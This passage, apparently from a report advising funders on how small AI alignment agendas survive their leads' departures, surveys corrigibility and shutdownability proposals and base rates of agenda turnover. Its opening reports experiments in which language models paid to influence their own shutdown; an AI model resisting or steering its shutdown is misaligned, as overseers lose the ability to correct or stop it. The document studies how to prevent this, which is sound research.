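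The more important test was whether the models would pay to influence shutdown, as in the legal example. Their training had not covered such choices. With the new reward, the share of answers in which they paid was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain. The method has some effect beyond its training tasks, but it doesn't yet produce models that reliably avoid trying to influence shutdown.

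An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported almost perfect scores, 0.998 and 0.999, for two other models. The researchers then found that the order of the options had partly caused their results, and repeated the experiments with larger models and shuffled options. Like Harms, they caught their own mistake, but they could correct it with a new experiment.

Thorstad's main objection to POST is that an agent following it achieves less than it could. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long life and collects 100, while a POST agent that chooses each half the time collects 50.5 on average. The loss grows with the value of the long life. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the length of life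 it chose. The loss matters less if people decide how long the agent runs, as they often can. It would matter a lot for an agent that has to keep itself running through a long project.

POST also covers less than corrigibility. Thornley argues that it would keep even an agent that wanted only paperclips from resisting shutdown, but it wouldn't make that agent honest or helpful while it ran.

This is the best staffed of the three proposals. Cullen, who is at Oxford, is first author and contact for the 2026 paper, and the other authors come from University College London, New College of Florida and Imperial College London, apart from Thornley and one independent researcher. The experiments would probably continue without Thornley. The theory is more exposed, because he is the sole author of the main paper. That paper also contains his answers to objections, such as the worry that traders could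 exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences. (He replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it.)

The April 2026 version of the experiments paper lists Thornley at MIT, and the Future of Life Institute's profile, *Elliott Thornley*, describes him as a postdoctoral associate there. Postdoctoral jobs are temporary, so a funder should ask where he works now and what he plans to do next. His forum profile lists 2026 posts on risk-averse AI systems and on another training method. He may reduce his work on POST without announcing that he has left it.

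### Nayebi: safety values that outrank the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an agent five values, in order of priority: defer to humans, keep its off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid side effects that are hard to reverse, and do its task. Each value has its own score, and the agent maximises a weighted total. Nayebi sets the weights so that no gain on the task can make up for breaking a safety rule.

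Suppose the weights are 73, 50, 42, 41 and 1, and the task score can be anything from −10 to 10. The agent scores 1 for deference if it asks a human before acting and −1 if it acts without asking, so it loses 2 × 73 = 146 points by not asking. Not asking gains it nothing for keeping the switch usable, because asking already does that. The most it could gain elsewhere is 84 points for truthfulness, 41 for avoiding side effects and 20 for the task, or 145 in total, so the agent asks.

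Nayebi proves that in a one-round game such an agent always asks when it can, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone. He extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, and puts an upper limit on the chance of failure when the agent has learned its values slightly wrong. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent that an attacker has modified will ever stop being corrigible, although checking a fixed number of steps is possible.

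The theorems' weakness is that they assume much of the hard work is already done. The agent defers because it has certain values in a certain order, and someone would still have to train an AI system that really had them in that order. They would also need scores for truthfulness and side effects that made sense outside a small formal game. The error limit for one round assumes that the learned total is close to the intended one in every situation, including those that never came up in training. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that for a large neural network. An agent that asks before every action would also need a human who could keep up with it.

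Nayebi is the paper's only author and was at Carnegie Mellon University when it came out in February 2026. The abstract describes proofs but no experiments. A university job may give him students who could continue the work, but the paper doesn't name any.

### Do rival proposals insure each other?

If three leads each have an independent 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that all three leave that year is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does is about 27%. A funder who would be happy with any of the proposals is therefore well protected, while one who values each for something the others lack should expect a loss roughly every four years.

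All three proposals start from the problem as Soares and colleagues stated it, so a newcomer who has learned that problem can read any of them. Other researchers can also reuse formal work on the problem without its authors' help. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives its own definition of the shutdown problem, in which an AI system acts, a human decides whether to stop it, and the system decides whether to obey. Nayebi used three of the paper's conditions and one of its theorems to show when his agent would benefit the people using it.

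What would be lost differs more.

| Proposal | What others could use now | What would most likely go with the lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAST | The informal definition, worked examples and a plan for experiments | Judgement about hard cases, and any replacement for the formula |
| POST | The reward function, the test questions and an experienced team | New theory, and answers to new objections |
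| Nayebi's values | Definitions and proofs | Extensions, and the first attempt to train such a system |

The proposals also suit different situations. CAST and Nayebi's framework both need training to give an AI system the right goals. POST is meant for cases where that training has failed, and Thornley thinks a simple pattern of choices will be easier to instil than a complicated human value. If Thornley left and the work stopped, neither of the others would replace POST. POST would not replace CAST either, because Harms also wants an AI system to accept changes to its goals and report its own faults. Nayebi's framework addresses some of the same aims, including honesty, but in a much more formal setting.

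Having rival proposals also doesn't protect against a mistake they all share. If Thorstad is right that capable AI systems will mostly stop when someone clearly asks them to and gives a reason, all three proposals lose much of their value, however many people work on them.

A common test would improve this insurance by letting people other than the leads compare the proposals. *ShutdownMod* (2026), whose subtitle describes turning any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, cites the POST experiments and might serve as that test, though it would fit POST best. CAST would need further tests of whether a model accepts changes and reports its own faults, and someone would first have to train a model to test. CAST has the broadest scope of the three proposals, but it is the most at risk because it has no published experiments, no working formula and no second person who has clearly shown that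 they could continue it.

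## What has happened when leading people left

Nobody seems to have studied what happens to alignment agendas after their leads leave. The best evidence comes from economists who followed the colleagues of scientists and inventors who died early, and from software researchers who followed projects that lost their main developers. Economists use deaths because a sudden death usually has nothing to do with how the research was going. People who quit may do so when their ideas are failing, which makes it hard to tell from a later fall in output how much they had contributed.

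### Collaborators lose output for years

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. On average, a co-author's publication rate, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. An MIT summary of the research, *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), adds that the decline appeared only several years after the death.

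The co-authors' output took years to decline, which suggests a shortage of new ideas more than a loss of help with the work. If they had mainly lost help, their output should have dropped at once, as half-finished papers stalled. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the decline mainly affected people who worked on similar ideas, and depended less on whether they had worked near the star or been socially close.

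The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a December 2007 draft, Azoulay and colleagues estimated a decline of 8 to 18% from the deaths of 137 scientists who were still active. The published estimate, based on 112 deaths, is much smaller. It is also an average over co-authors, most of whom had other partners and projects of their own, so someone who gets nearly all their research problems from one lead could lose far more. Wentworth's estimate of how much Lorell helps him implies a loss roughly ten times the academic average, though this is a self-assessment.

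In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked tax and patent records for American inventors from 1996 to 2012 and compared those whose co-inventor had died early with similar inventors who had not lost one. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned about 4% less and produced about 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. Close-knit teams accounted for most of the effect, and partnerships became more valuable the longer they lasted.

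That is probably the nearest parallel to Kosoy and Appel or to Wentworth and Lorell. It suggests that an equally talented new hire would not immediately replace a long-time collaborator. But many inventors work for companies that can move them to another project, while a theorist living on a grant may have no other project to join.

### Outsiders sometimes bring in new work

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) matched the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early with similar subfields, and compared how publications and funding changed after the death. The dead scientists' collaborators published much less in those subfields. Other scientists published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version. The extra articles drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited, and their authors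 were more likely to be new to the subfield.

Azoulay and colleagues attribute this to outsiders' reluctance to challenge a leader who is still there. Even after a leader died, outsiders entered only subfields that were reasonably open to outside ideas and willing to support them. The study concludes that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". This is some of the best evidence for being relaxed about departures, because a field can gain from losing its most important person.

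The 2010 and 2019 findings are compatible, since the first concerns the star's collaborators and the second the star's subject. The collaborators' total output fell by only a few per cent, but their output in the star's subfield fell steeply. Many of them probably kept publishing on other topics, though this is only an inference because the samples differ. A small agenda could end in the same way, even if nobody gave up research.

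Whether newcomers make up for the loss depends on how many outsiders there are to begin with. In this invented example, collaborators' papers fall by 40% and outsiders' papers rise by 8.6% in both cases.

| | Collaborators' papers per year | Outsiders' papers per year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology subfield, before | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Biology subfield, after | 6 | 108.6 | 114.6 |
| Small alignment agenda, before | 5 | 1 | 6 |
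| Small alignment agenda, after | 3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The biology subfield grows slightly, while the alignment agenda loses almost a third of its papers.

### Software projects that lost their main developers

In 2019, Avelino and colleagues followed up their work on the truck factor by studying projects that had lost the developers it counts. Of the 1,932 popular GitHub projects they examined, 315 (16%) had at some point lost all their main developers. New developers took over 128 of those, so 41% survived.

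In a survey, the rescuers said they stepped in mainly because they used the software themselves. Their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the project's code. In alignment, a mathematical theory of agents has no users whose work breaks when maintenance stops, so that motive is missing. Permission is less of an obstacle because anybody may extend a published theorem, although a successor may still need the lead's unpublished notes.

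The 41% figure is probably too optimistic for an agenda like CAST, which has no crowd of volunteers to draw on. Someone who takes over a software project can also test a change by running the software, while it can take months to find out whether a new definition of corrigibility is any good.

### What carries over to an agenda of three people

The losses among collaborators should carry over to a three-person agenda and may well be larger there, because the surviving colleagues depend more on the lead's ideas than a typical co-author in biology does, and have fewer other people to get ideas from. The growth in outsiders' work is much less likely to carry over, because it needs a neighbouring field with people ready to enter.

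It also seems to depend on the star having kept people out, whether deliberately or not. Small alignment agendas mostly have trouble attracting people. Kosoy and Harms, for example, have both looked publicly for people to work with. If either of them left, no one would be waiting to enter.

A weaker version of the effect is still possible. Someone might avoid natural abstractions because Wentworth has worked on them for years, and a funder might regard the subject as already covered. His departure could make room for people with other definitions, such as readers of Eisenstat's theory of condensation. But the newcomers in biology brought different ideas and didn't continue the star's programme, so a funder backing natural latents couldn't count on newcomers to continue the theory.

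The three programmes also differ in how close they are to a larger field. Learning theorists already prove results similar to those of infra-Bayesianism, and machine-learning researchers already run the POST experiments. No comparable group does work similar to CAST, so the pessimistic result fits CAST best.

The effects of a lead's death are an imperfect guide to the effects of a resignation. A lead who takes another job can still answer questions and hand over notes, so the loss should be smaller. A lead who resigns because the idea has failed may discourage others from continuing, which a death would not. All four studies also predate AI models that could help a successor, as GPT-6 Astra helped Kosoy and Pathak.

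### Eleven small alignment agendas, 2023 to 2025

Three annual reviews of AI safety research can be used to estimate a rough base rate for alignment itself. In the first, compiled in 2023, Gavin and others estimated that eleven agendas had two or fewer full-time equivalents, counting estimates marked as uncertain. Some of these entries name more than two people because not everyone worked on the agenda full time.

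The table follows the eleven through *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and the 2025 edition from Arb Research, using this rule:

- **Continuing:** the later review has an entry with the same aim, even if merged or renamed, and names at least one of the people from 2023.
- **Under others:** the later review has an entry with the same aim but names none of those people.
- **Absent:** the later review has no entry with the same aim.

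| Agenda in 2023 | People in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Kosoy | Continuing | Continuing |
| Natural abstractions | Wentworth | Continuing | Continuing |
| Social-instinct AGI, later called brain-like AGI safety | Byrnes | Continuing | Continuing |
| Provably safe systems (AI that must prove its actions are safe) | Omohundro, Tegmark | Continuing, merged | Continuing, merged |
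| Supervising AIs improving AIs (tracking how models change as they train themselves) | Pope, Thibodeau, Dudney, Engeler | Continuing | Continuing |
| Mild optimisation (AI that settles for "good enough") | Gillen | Under others | Under others |
| Boundaries (formalising the separation between an agent and its surroundings) | Lakin, Critch, "Davidad" | Continuing | Absent |
| Algorithm interpretability (whether a model learns to learn) | Levoso | Absent | Absent |
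| Sharp left turn (originally, how a sudden jump in AI capability might defeat alignment) | Kwa, Barnett, Hebbar | Absent | Absent |
| Disempowerment formalism (defining loss of power mathematically) | Fornasiere, Greiner | Absent | Absent |
| Performative prediction (stopping AI from making its own forecasts come true) | Hudson | Absent | Absent |

The 2023 review named nobody for mild optimisation, so the table uses Gillen, whose work it listed there.

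In 2024, six agendas were continuing, one was under others and four were absent. By 2025, five were continuing, one was under others and five were absent, so 45% had disappeared from the reviews within two years. With only eleven cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 77%, which is too wide to support much more than the claim that agendas this small often disappear. Gavin's experience is consistent with this, as he wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field.

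Under a stricter rule, an agenda counts as continuing only if the 2025 entry names one of its 2023 people as an author of work listed there. Only the agendas of Kosoy, Wentworth and Byrnes clearly qualify. Provably safe systems had become part of a larger programme with 10 to 100 FTEs, and the review does not name Omohundro or Tegmark as an author of that year's work. The review still named Engeler under the agenda on AIs improving AIs, but all the work it listed with named authors was by other people.

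The three agendas that clearly continued are therefore the ones whose leads stayed. They are evidence that some leads persist for years, but a funder can't use them to judge what would happen if those leads left. In none of the eleven did a successor clearly take over a departed lead's own theory. Mild optimisation comes closest, but by 2025 its entry included a Google DeepMind training method and a set of tests for runaway behaviour in language models. These share an aim with Gillen's work, but nothing in the entry indicates that they build on it.

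### Why an absent agenda may not have ended

The reviews changed their categories each year, so an agenda could lose its entry while the research continued. Shard theory, which explains an agent's behaviour as the product of many competing influences, had four FTEs in the 2023 review. The 2024 review listed its "descendents", including gradient routing, a method that confines what a model learns to chosen parts of its network. By 2025 shard theory had no entry, but gradient routing appeared under methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models, a much larger line of work.

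The compilers can also miss someone. Byrnes was not in the 2024 review when it came out, and the compilers added him after he left a comment linking to his latest research. Without that comment, the table would show one of the most persistent agendas in the field as absent for a year.

Moves between institutions cause similar confusion. The 2024 review put David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge in its "graveyard" of inactive work, but listed his laboratory at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as active. It also listed OpenAI's superalignment agenda as active after the team's leaders had left. When a reader questioned this, one of the compilers replied that the agenda was still active elsewhere in the community, and the reader agreed. Whether the agenda counts as having ended therefore depends on whether a review tracks teams or research aims.

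At least one of the five missing agendas seems to have ended, probably before the count began. The 2023 review said that Kwa, Barnett and Hebbar had worked on the sharp left turn "in the past", and listed a postmortem as their output. Leaving that agenda out lowers the two-year disappearance rate slightly, from five in eleven to four in ten.

### Whether size made the difference

If dependence on one or two people caused these disappearances, somewhat larger agendas should have lasted better. The same reviews allow a rough check. In 2023, nine agendas had estimates between 2.5 and 5 FTEs. At least four of them had no entry of their own by 2025:

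- shard theory
- a study of how language models interact, which the 2024 review declared inactive
- a company selling tools for interpreting AI models
- a plan for an AI system to work out its own goal from a mathematical definition

Another two agendas are hard to classify because parts of the work reappeared under other headings. Depending on how those two are counted, between 44% and 67% are absent, compared with 45% of the smaller agendas.

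The nine cases suggest that much of the disappearance in these reviews comes from general turnover in a young field, including changes in how people describe it, so it would be a mistake to blame the whole 45% on concentration. Nine cases are too few to show that larger teams are no safer.

Money may explain part of the rest. The 2023 review listed budgets for all five missing agendas, ranging from $33,200 to $269,200, but for only one of the six that remained. A modest grant to one or two people usually pays for a project with an end date, so some of the missing agendas may have finished as planned or failed to win a second grant. The compilers may also have found budgets more easily for small public grants, which would exaggerate the pattern.

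Some researchers stayed in the field after their agendas disappeared from the list. By 2025, Thomas Kwa was measuring the length of tasks that AI systems could complete, and Chris Lakin had published on a different approach to alignment. Similarly, the collaborators in biology seem to have changed subjects more often than they stopped publishing.

The survival count therefore can't be used as a departure rate, because an agenda can also go missing from the reviews when it is finished, loses funding, changes its name or is overlooked. A funder could find out which of these happened by writing to the people behind the five missing agendas and asking why the work stopped, whether anyone had offered to continue it, and what that person would have needed. Five replies would be a small sample, but they would provide information that the reviews didn't collect.

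## Estimating what would be lost

A funder who has counted an agenda's contributors and read its papers still has to decide how much protecting it is worth. A rough estimate comes from multiplying three numbers:

expected loss = p × s × V

Here p is the probability that the lead leaves within some period, s is the share of the work that nobody would then continue, and V is the value of the work still to be done when the lead leaves. All three are guesses, but two people who disagree about the estimate can at least find out which guess they disagree about.

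### Setting the three terms

Nobody seems to publish departure rates for alignment leads, so estimates of p have to rest on when the lead's grants end, whether a doctorate or temporary job is about to finish, and what else the lead could be doing. A yearly rate from 5% to 30% would be defensible for most leads, which gives a 14% to 66% chance that a lead leaves within three years.

To estimate s, a funder can list the work planned for the next few years and ask who would still do each part. Kosoy named three focus areas when she requested money to hire a third researcher. Of her three descriptions, only the one about settings with several agents mentions infra-Bayesianism. Suppose Appel would continue that area, nobody would continue the other two, and all three matter equally. Then s is two thirds. An estimate like this could easily be off by 20 or 30 percentage points.

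V is by far the least certain. Wentworth and his harshest critics could easily differ by a factor of a hundred about what another year of his research is worth. A funder can estimate V by asking what they would pay for another year of the work if nobody else would fund it, then subtracting what the year costs, because if the agenda ends, that money can pay for something else. The subtraction is easy to forget, but it matters because there is little reason to protect an agenda worth only slightly more than it costs.

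In an illustrative case, an agenda costs $400,000 a year, about what CORAL reported spending, and the funder thinks a year of its work is worth $1 million, for a net value of $600,000 a year. The lead works alone and has a 15% chance of leaving each year, so the chance of leaving within three years is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. If the lead leaves in that time, about 1.6 of the three years' work is left undone on average, so V, the net value of that work, is about $960,000. If 80% of the work would stop, the expected loss is 0.39 × 0.8 × $960,000, or about $300,000. Removing the risk completely would be worth no more than that.

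If the departure rate is 5% and 40% of the work would stop, the expected loss falls to about $50,000. If the rate is 30% and all the work would stop, the loss rises to nearly $700,000. This range doesn't yet account for uncertainty about the value of the work.

### When people leave for the same reason

Now suppose the agenda has two contributors, either of whom could continue it alone. Each has a 15% chance of leaving each year, they decide independently, and nobody replaces a person who leaves. Each then has a 39% chance of leaving within three years, so the chance that both are gone by then is 39% of 39%, or 15%.

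Contributors often share a funder or a host, though. Suppose 5 points of the 15% come from a shared cause that would make both leave at once. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Find each person's own rate. To stay for a year, someone has to escape both causes, so 0.95 × (1 − own rate) = 0.85, and the own rate is about 10.5%.
2. The chance that the shared cause strikes within three years is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.
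3. The chance that one person leaves for their own reasons is 1 − 0.895³, or 28.3%. The chance that both do is 28.3% of 28.3%, or 8.0%.
4. The agenda loses both people if the shared cause strikes, or if it doesn't and both leave anyway: 14.3% + 85.7% × 8.0% = 21%.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Part of the 15% rate due to a shared cause | One contributor | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
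| None | 39% | 15% | 6% |
| 5 points | 39% | 21% | 16% |
| 10 points | 39% | 29% | 27% |
| All 15 points | 39% | 39% | 39% |

Adding a third contributor lowers the risk a lot if none of it is shared, but very little if most of it is. In the 5-point case, the risk would stay at 14% or higher however many people were hired.

To find shared causes, a funder can list each contributor's funders and employer. Kosoy's group had five sources of money, so one refusal probably wouldn't end it, though several funders could lose interest in the same year. The lead's departure can also be a shared cause, since Appel might have to leave if Kosoy left and took her personal grants with her. Some causes can affect separate agendas. MIRI was one of Kosoy's funders and employed Harms in late 2025, so a policy change there could hurt both infra-Bayesianism and CAST.

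A funder can also count the second contributor twice. If p is the chance that both people leave, s should be close to 100%, because hardly anyone would remain. If p is the chance that the lead alone leaves, s should be lower, because the colleague might continue. Multiplying the low p from the first case by the low s from the second makes the agenda look much safer than it is.

### How long the work can still matter

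The three-year period in these examples was arbitrary. A funder needs to know how long human work on the agenda could still make a difference, and forecasters disagree about this by decades.

At the short end, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters, who work with the AI Futures Project, also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They rely mainly on METR, which measures what AI systems can do and estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

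The longer forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its panel considered AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance of it by 2039. The median forecast among superforecasters, who are generalists with good forecasting records, was 2047.

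Different definitions explain only part of the gap, since AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would presumably meet most of the panel's definition too. The newer forecast probably deserves more weight, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate, and AI progress had already nearly overtaken one of the panel's short-term forecasts. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. By METR's measurement, AI had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

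But the short forecast is new, and the forecasters say they published it quickly and may have made modelling errors. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines hadn't changed much. Other forecasts fall in between. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

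Finding and training a successor can take years, and three is not a pessimistic guess. Kosoy advertised a job explaining infra-Bayesianism in March 2022 and one for a mathematician a month later. She followed these with a prize and fast track into research that September, a track in the MATS mentorship programme in 2023 and a call for interest in another mentorship programme in February 2025. Some of the people she reached may have done good work out of public view, but after more than four years, only Ogren and Pathak have joined Appel as plausible candidates to continue the research, and it isn't clear that either could.

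The next table assumes that a successor who started now would be ready at the end of 2029. It also keeps the departure rate at 15% throughout, although the rate is unlikely to stay constant for decades.

| Work matters until the end of | Forecast | Chance a lone lead has left by then | Useful years from the successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | AI Futures Project | 15% | 0 |
| 2030 | Patel | 48% | 1 |
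| 2039 | Experts' 25% point | 88% | 10 |
| 2050 | Experts' median | 98% | 21 |

If the shortest forecast is right, the successor will be ready two years too late. Training would also do harm, because a lead who spent a fifth of the last useful year teaching would give up a fifth of the research that still mattered. But a funder who puts 70% on 2027 and 30% on 2039 should expect three useful years from a successor on average, all of them from the case in which the short forecast is wrong.

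However, AI researchers might not end the need for human ones. In his 2025 update, Wentworth wrote that even on short timelines he expects human understanding to be the main bottleneck, because someone has to tell real progress from "slop". He plans to keep working on foundational questions until very late. But AI systems that could do original theory might continue an agenda from its written record, and s would then be much smaller than it is today.

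### What to ask the lead, and what to ask everyone else

*Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* is a published example of a funder questioning a lead. A Long-Term Future Fund evaluator considering Wentworth's application asked him to explain natural latents and how they would help. The conversation seems to have happened before Wentworth and Lorell tried to build their image editor.

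The evaluator began by describing the agenda as he understood it and inviting corrections. He later proposed a counterexample to the definition. If someone carves a social security number into two oak trees, an observer who sees every oak but one can still read the number, so it seems to count as part of what oaks have in common. Wentworth replied that the definition should usually allow for more than one unseen tree, which excludes the number. He added that a number carved into enough oaks would become part of the concept, because people can change which concepts are natural by changing the world.

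That is a good answer, but it makes the definition stricter than the one Wentworth had just stated, under which the observer loses only one part. A funder could give Lorell a new puzzle of this kind. If he saw which condition to tighten and why, that would be some evidence that he could extend the theory alone.

The evaluator also asked why Wentworth wanted to build products instead of writing up his results. Wentworth said that "close to zero" people had usefully built on his technical work, and that fewer than half a dozen had usefully found problems in it. The evaluator thought six people was decent and wasn't sure quantum mechanics or relativity had needed more. A few good critics may well be enough to check a theory, but if hardly anyone builds on it, the work will probably end when the lead researcher stops.

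Another reason Wentworth didn't publish was that his results might be dangerous to share in exactly the cases where they were most useful. A lead who withholds results for safety deliberately raises s, so a funder should ask who else knows those results.

Some readers disliked the whole exercise. One argued that researchers who must justify themselves start to favour ideas that are easy to explain, and that exceptional researchers should be free to follow their own judgement. Another made the opposite complaint that Wentworth's work seemed unconnected to any real AI system. The first reader has a point about funding decisions, but questions about continuity are mostly factual, and the lead can answer them without defending the idea.

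The conversation hardly touches on who could continue the work. A funder could add these questions for the lead:

- When does your money end, and what would you do if nobody renewed it?
- Who has used one of your results for something you hadn't thought of?
- Which results have you not published, and who else understands them?
- What finding would persuade you to drop the central idea?
- By what year would this work have to succeed to be useful?

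Colleagues, critics and former collaborators need different ones:

- Can you explain the main claim with an example that isn't in the lead's papers?
- What did you have to ask the lead because you couldn't find it in writing?
- If you stopped working on this, why?
- What would have to be true for another year of the work to be worth its cost?

### Did the lead leave, or did the idea fail?

A funder who treats every departure as the loss of a good idea will overestimate the damage. Suppose that 50 of 100 agendas are based on sound ideas, and that in a given year 10% of leads with sound ideas leave, along with 30% of those with unsound ones. Five sound agendas and fifteen unsound ones then lose their leads. Even a funder who assumed that only half of these twenty were sound would count ten valuable agendas lost instead of five.

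A lead's stated reason for leaving isn't enough to show whether they still believe in the idea, because people rarely announce that their idea has failed, and someone losing faith in it is also more open to job offers. A better test is to ask whether the lead would advise an equally able person with full funding to take over. Someone who left because of illness or for a higher salary can easily say yes, while someone who stopped believing in the idea will probably suggest a different problem. It also helps to look at what the lead works on next and whether colleagues who are able to continue the work do so.

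Leads can also lose faith in one part of an agenda without abandoning the whole agenda. Harms rejected his formula but still thinks corrigibility is the right target. Wentworth moved his main focus away from natural latents, though he says the overall plan has changed little. A funder should therefore value each part of an agenda separately, since there is no point in training a successor for a part that the lead dropped for good reason.

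### One scoring sheet for the three programmes

The sheet scores each programme from 0 to 3 on four questions, and higher is safer.

- **Independent contributors:** nobody but the lead (0), someone who might continue (1), someone who probably could (2), two or more such people (3).
- **Written record:** hardly anything (0), the main ideas, but a newcomer would need the lead (1), enough to learn the established work alone (2), enough to pick up the current work as well (3).
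- **Outside uptake:** none (0), explanation or criticism (1), outsiders have built something with the ideas (2), outsiders have extended them (3).
- **Shared causes:** one event would remove everybody (0), considerable overlap in money or host (1), little known overlap (2), clearly separate (3).

Corrigibility has two rows because its proposals differ so much. Nayebi's has one paper and one author, so there is little to score yet.

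| Programme | Contributors | Written record | Outside uptake | Shared causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Natural abstractions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrigibility: CAST | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrigibility: POST | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

**Infra-Bayesianism.** This agenda scores 2 for contributors because of Appel, assuming Appel is still active. *New Paper*, the announcement of Appel's 2025 paper with Kosoy, explicitly calls Appel, under the name Diffractor, the first author. The order of names on the paper wouldn't prove this by itself, because learning theorists usually list authors alphabetically.

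Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* teaches the basics in five parts. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* covers the background, and she has used it with the researchers she mentors at MATS. The score for the written record stays at 2 because the more general theory and the newer focus areas have less teaching material.

Outside uptake gets a 2 because Aryal and colleagues built a working agent. Acceptance at a leading conference doesn't count, because reviewers can check a paper without using it. Acceptance may still help with recruitment. Vinayak Pathak co-wrote the paper directly after Appel and Kosoy's in the 2025 *Proceedings of Thirty Eighth Conference on Learning Theory*, and he was at CORAL by 2026. This could be a coincidence. Shared causes get a 1 because one small group employs the main contributors and part of its money was Kosoy's own.

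**Natural abstractions.** Lorell might be able to continue the agenda, but he has published nothing on his own that shows he could set its direction. The translation theorem is easy to learn from the paper, but Duleba needed Wentworth to explain much of the rest. Outsiders have explained and criticised the theory more than they have built on it. Wentworth and Lorell also share two funders.

**CAST.** Ram Potham's work without Harms is a better guide to whether he could take over CAST than their co-authorship. Arb Research lists a safety case for a language model based on CAST that Potham wrote alone, and a paper with Jobst Heitzig on measuring human power, which Harms's formula was also meant to measure. So Potham might continue CAST, but he may prefer his own approach. The written record is clear about the basic idea and its known flaws. Most outside responses to CAST have been critical.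 Harms and Potham did not share an employer in 2025, so they are less likely to leave together.

**POST.** Cullen's team could probably continue the experiments, and their reward function and test questions are published. The theory still depends on Thornley, so POST doesn't get a 3 for contributors. Outsiders have criticised and cited POST, but there is no clear case of an unconnected group using it to train agents. The team's members work at several universities, though a funder should check whether one grant pays for most of the work.

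Adding up the scores would be a mistake. CAST's score of 2 for shared causes matters little until a second person can continue the work, and a good written record doesn't help if nobody wants to use it.

The scores are more useful for choosing s. A reasonable first guess is that a third of the work would stop if POST lost its lead, half if infra-Bayesianism did, and 80 to 90% if natural abstractions or CAST did. If all four leads had a departure rate of 15%, the expected loss over three years would be about 7% of the planned work for POST, 10% for infra-Bayesianism and 18% for the other two. Those figures differ by less than a factor of three, while informed people disagree far more about what the work is worth. A funder with a week to make the estimate should therefore spend most of it talking to the critics.

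## Preparing an agenda to outlast its lead

A funder can help more of an agenda continue after its lead leaves by getting more of the lead's knowledge into writing, or by helping someone learn enough to take over. Infra-Bayesianism is the best case to learn from, because its researchers have tried most of the options open to a small group.

### Getting the theory into writing

In March 2022, about a year and a half after the first infra-Bayesian posts, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to explain the theory better. Several people had told him they "bounced off" the posts. He had worked carefully through the first three and gone back to his notes more than once, but still couldn't use the ideas confidently in his own research.

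The replies showed how few people had the knowledge. When a reader asked what an infradistribution was, another commenter gave a helpful answer but had forgotten why an agent can't simply update every probability distribution in a set. One of the theory's creators explained that the agent would stop following its own plans, and added that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in 1993. A successor who didn't know about that earlier work could waste weeks rediscovering the rule.

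According to a later reply, someone got the job and produced some work. There is no public figure for the cost, though one commenter had guessed that a few 100-hour writing tasks might need $50,000 to $100,000.

The next year, a contest offered a far smaller sum, $1,480, for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. According to *Result of the Bounty/Contest to Explain Infra-Bayes*, nobody delivered exactly that, but David Matolcsi received three quarters of the money for an explanation without mathematics. The sponsor called it the best conceptual account so far. Matolcsi had published his mostly critical review of the theory two months earlier, so a funder looking for someone to explain an agenda should consider its critics.

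Explanations don't teach people to prove things, so Appel wrote exercises that lead readers to invent the basic theory for themselves. In a comment under Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, Appel reported being stuck because the exercises varied a lot in difficulty and useful feedback had to come from someone who had worked through all of them. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen then took on the first sheet as a student project and added definitions, proof sketches and commentary. Others tested the problems.

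Appel published the result as *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (2022). One reader wrote up a full set of solutions, and several others pointed out mistakes. The sheet covers only one early theorem, which Appel admitted was fairly far removed from most of the later work. But outsiders did much of the polishing, and the project seems to have taken little of Kosoy's time. A funder could once have treated a set of solutions as evidence that somebody had learned the basics alone. AI models can now solve such problems, so a funder would have to ask for the solutions in conversation.

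### What prizes produced

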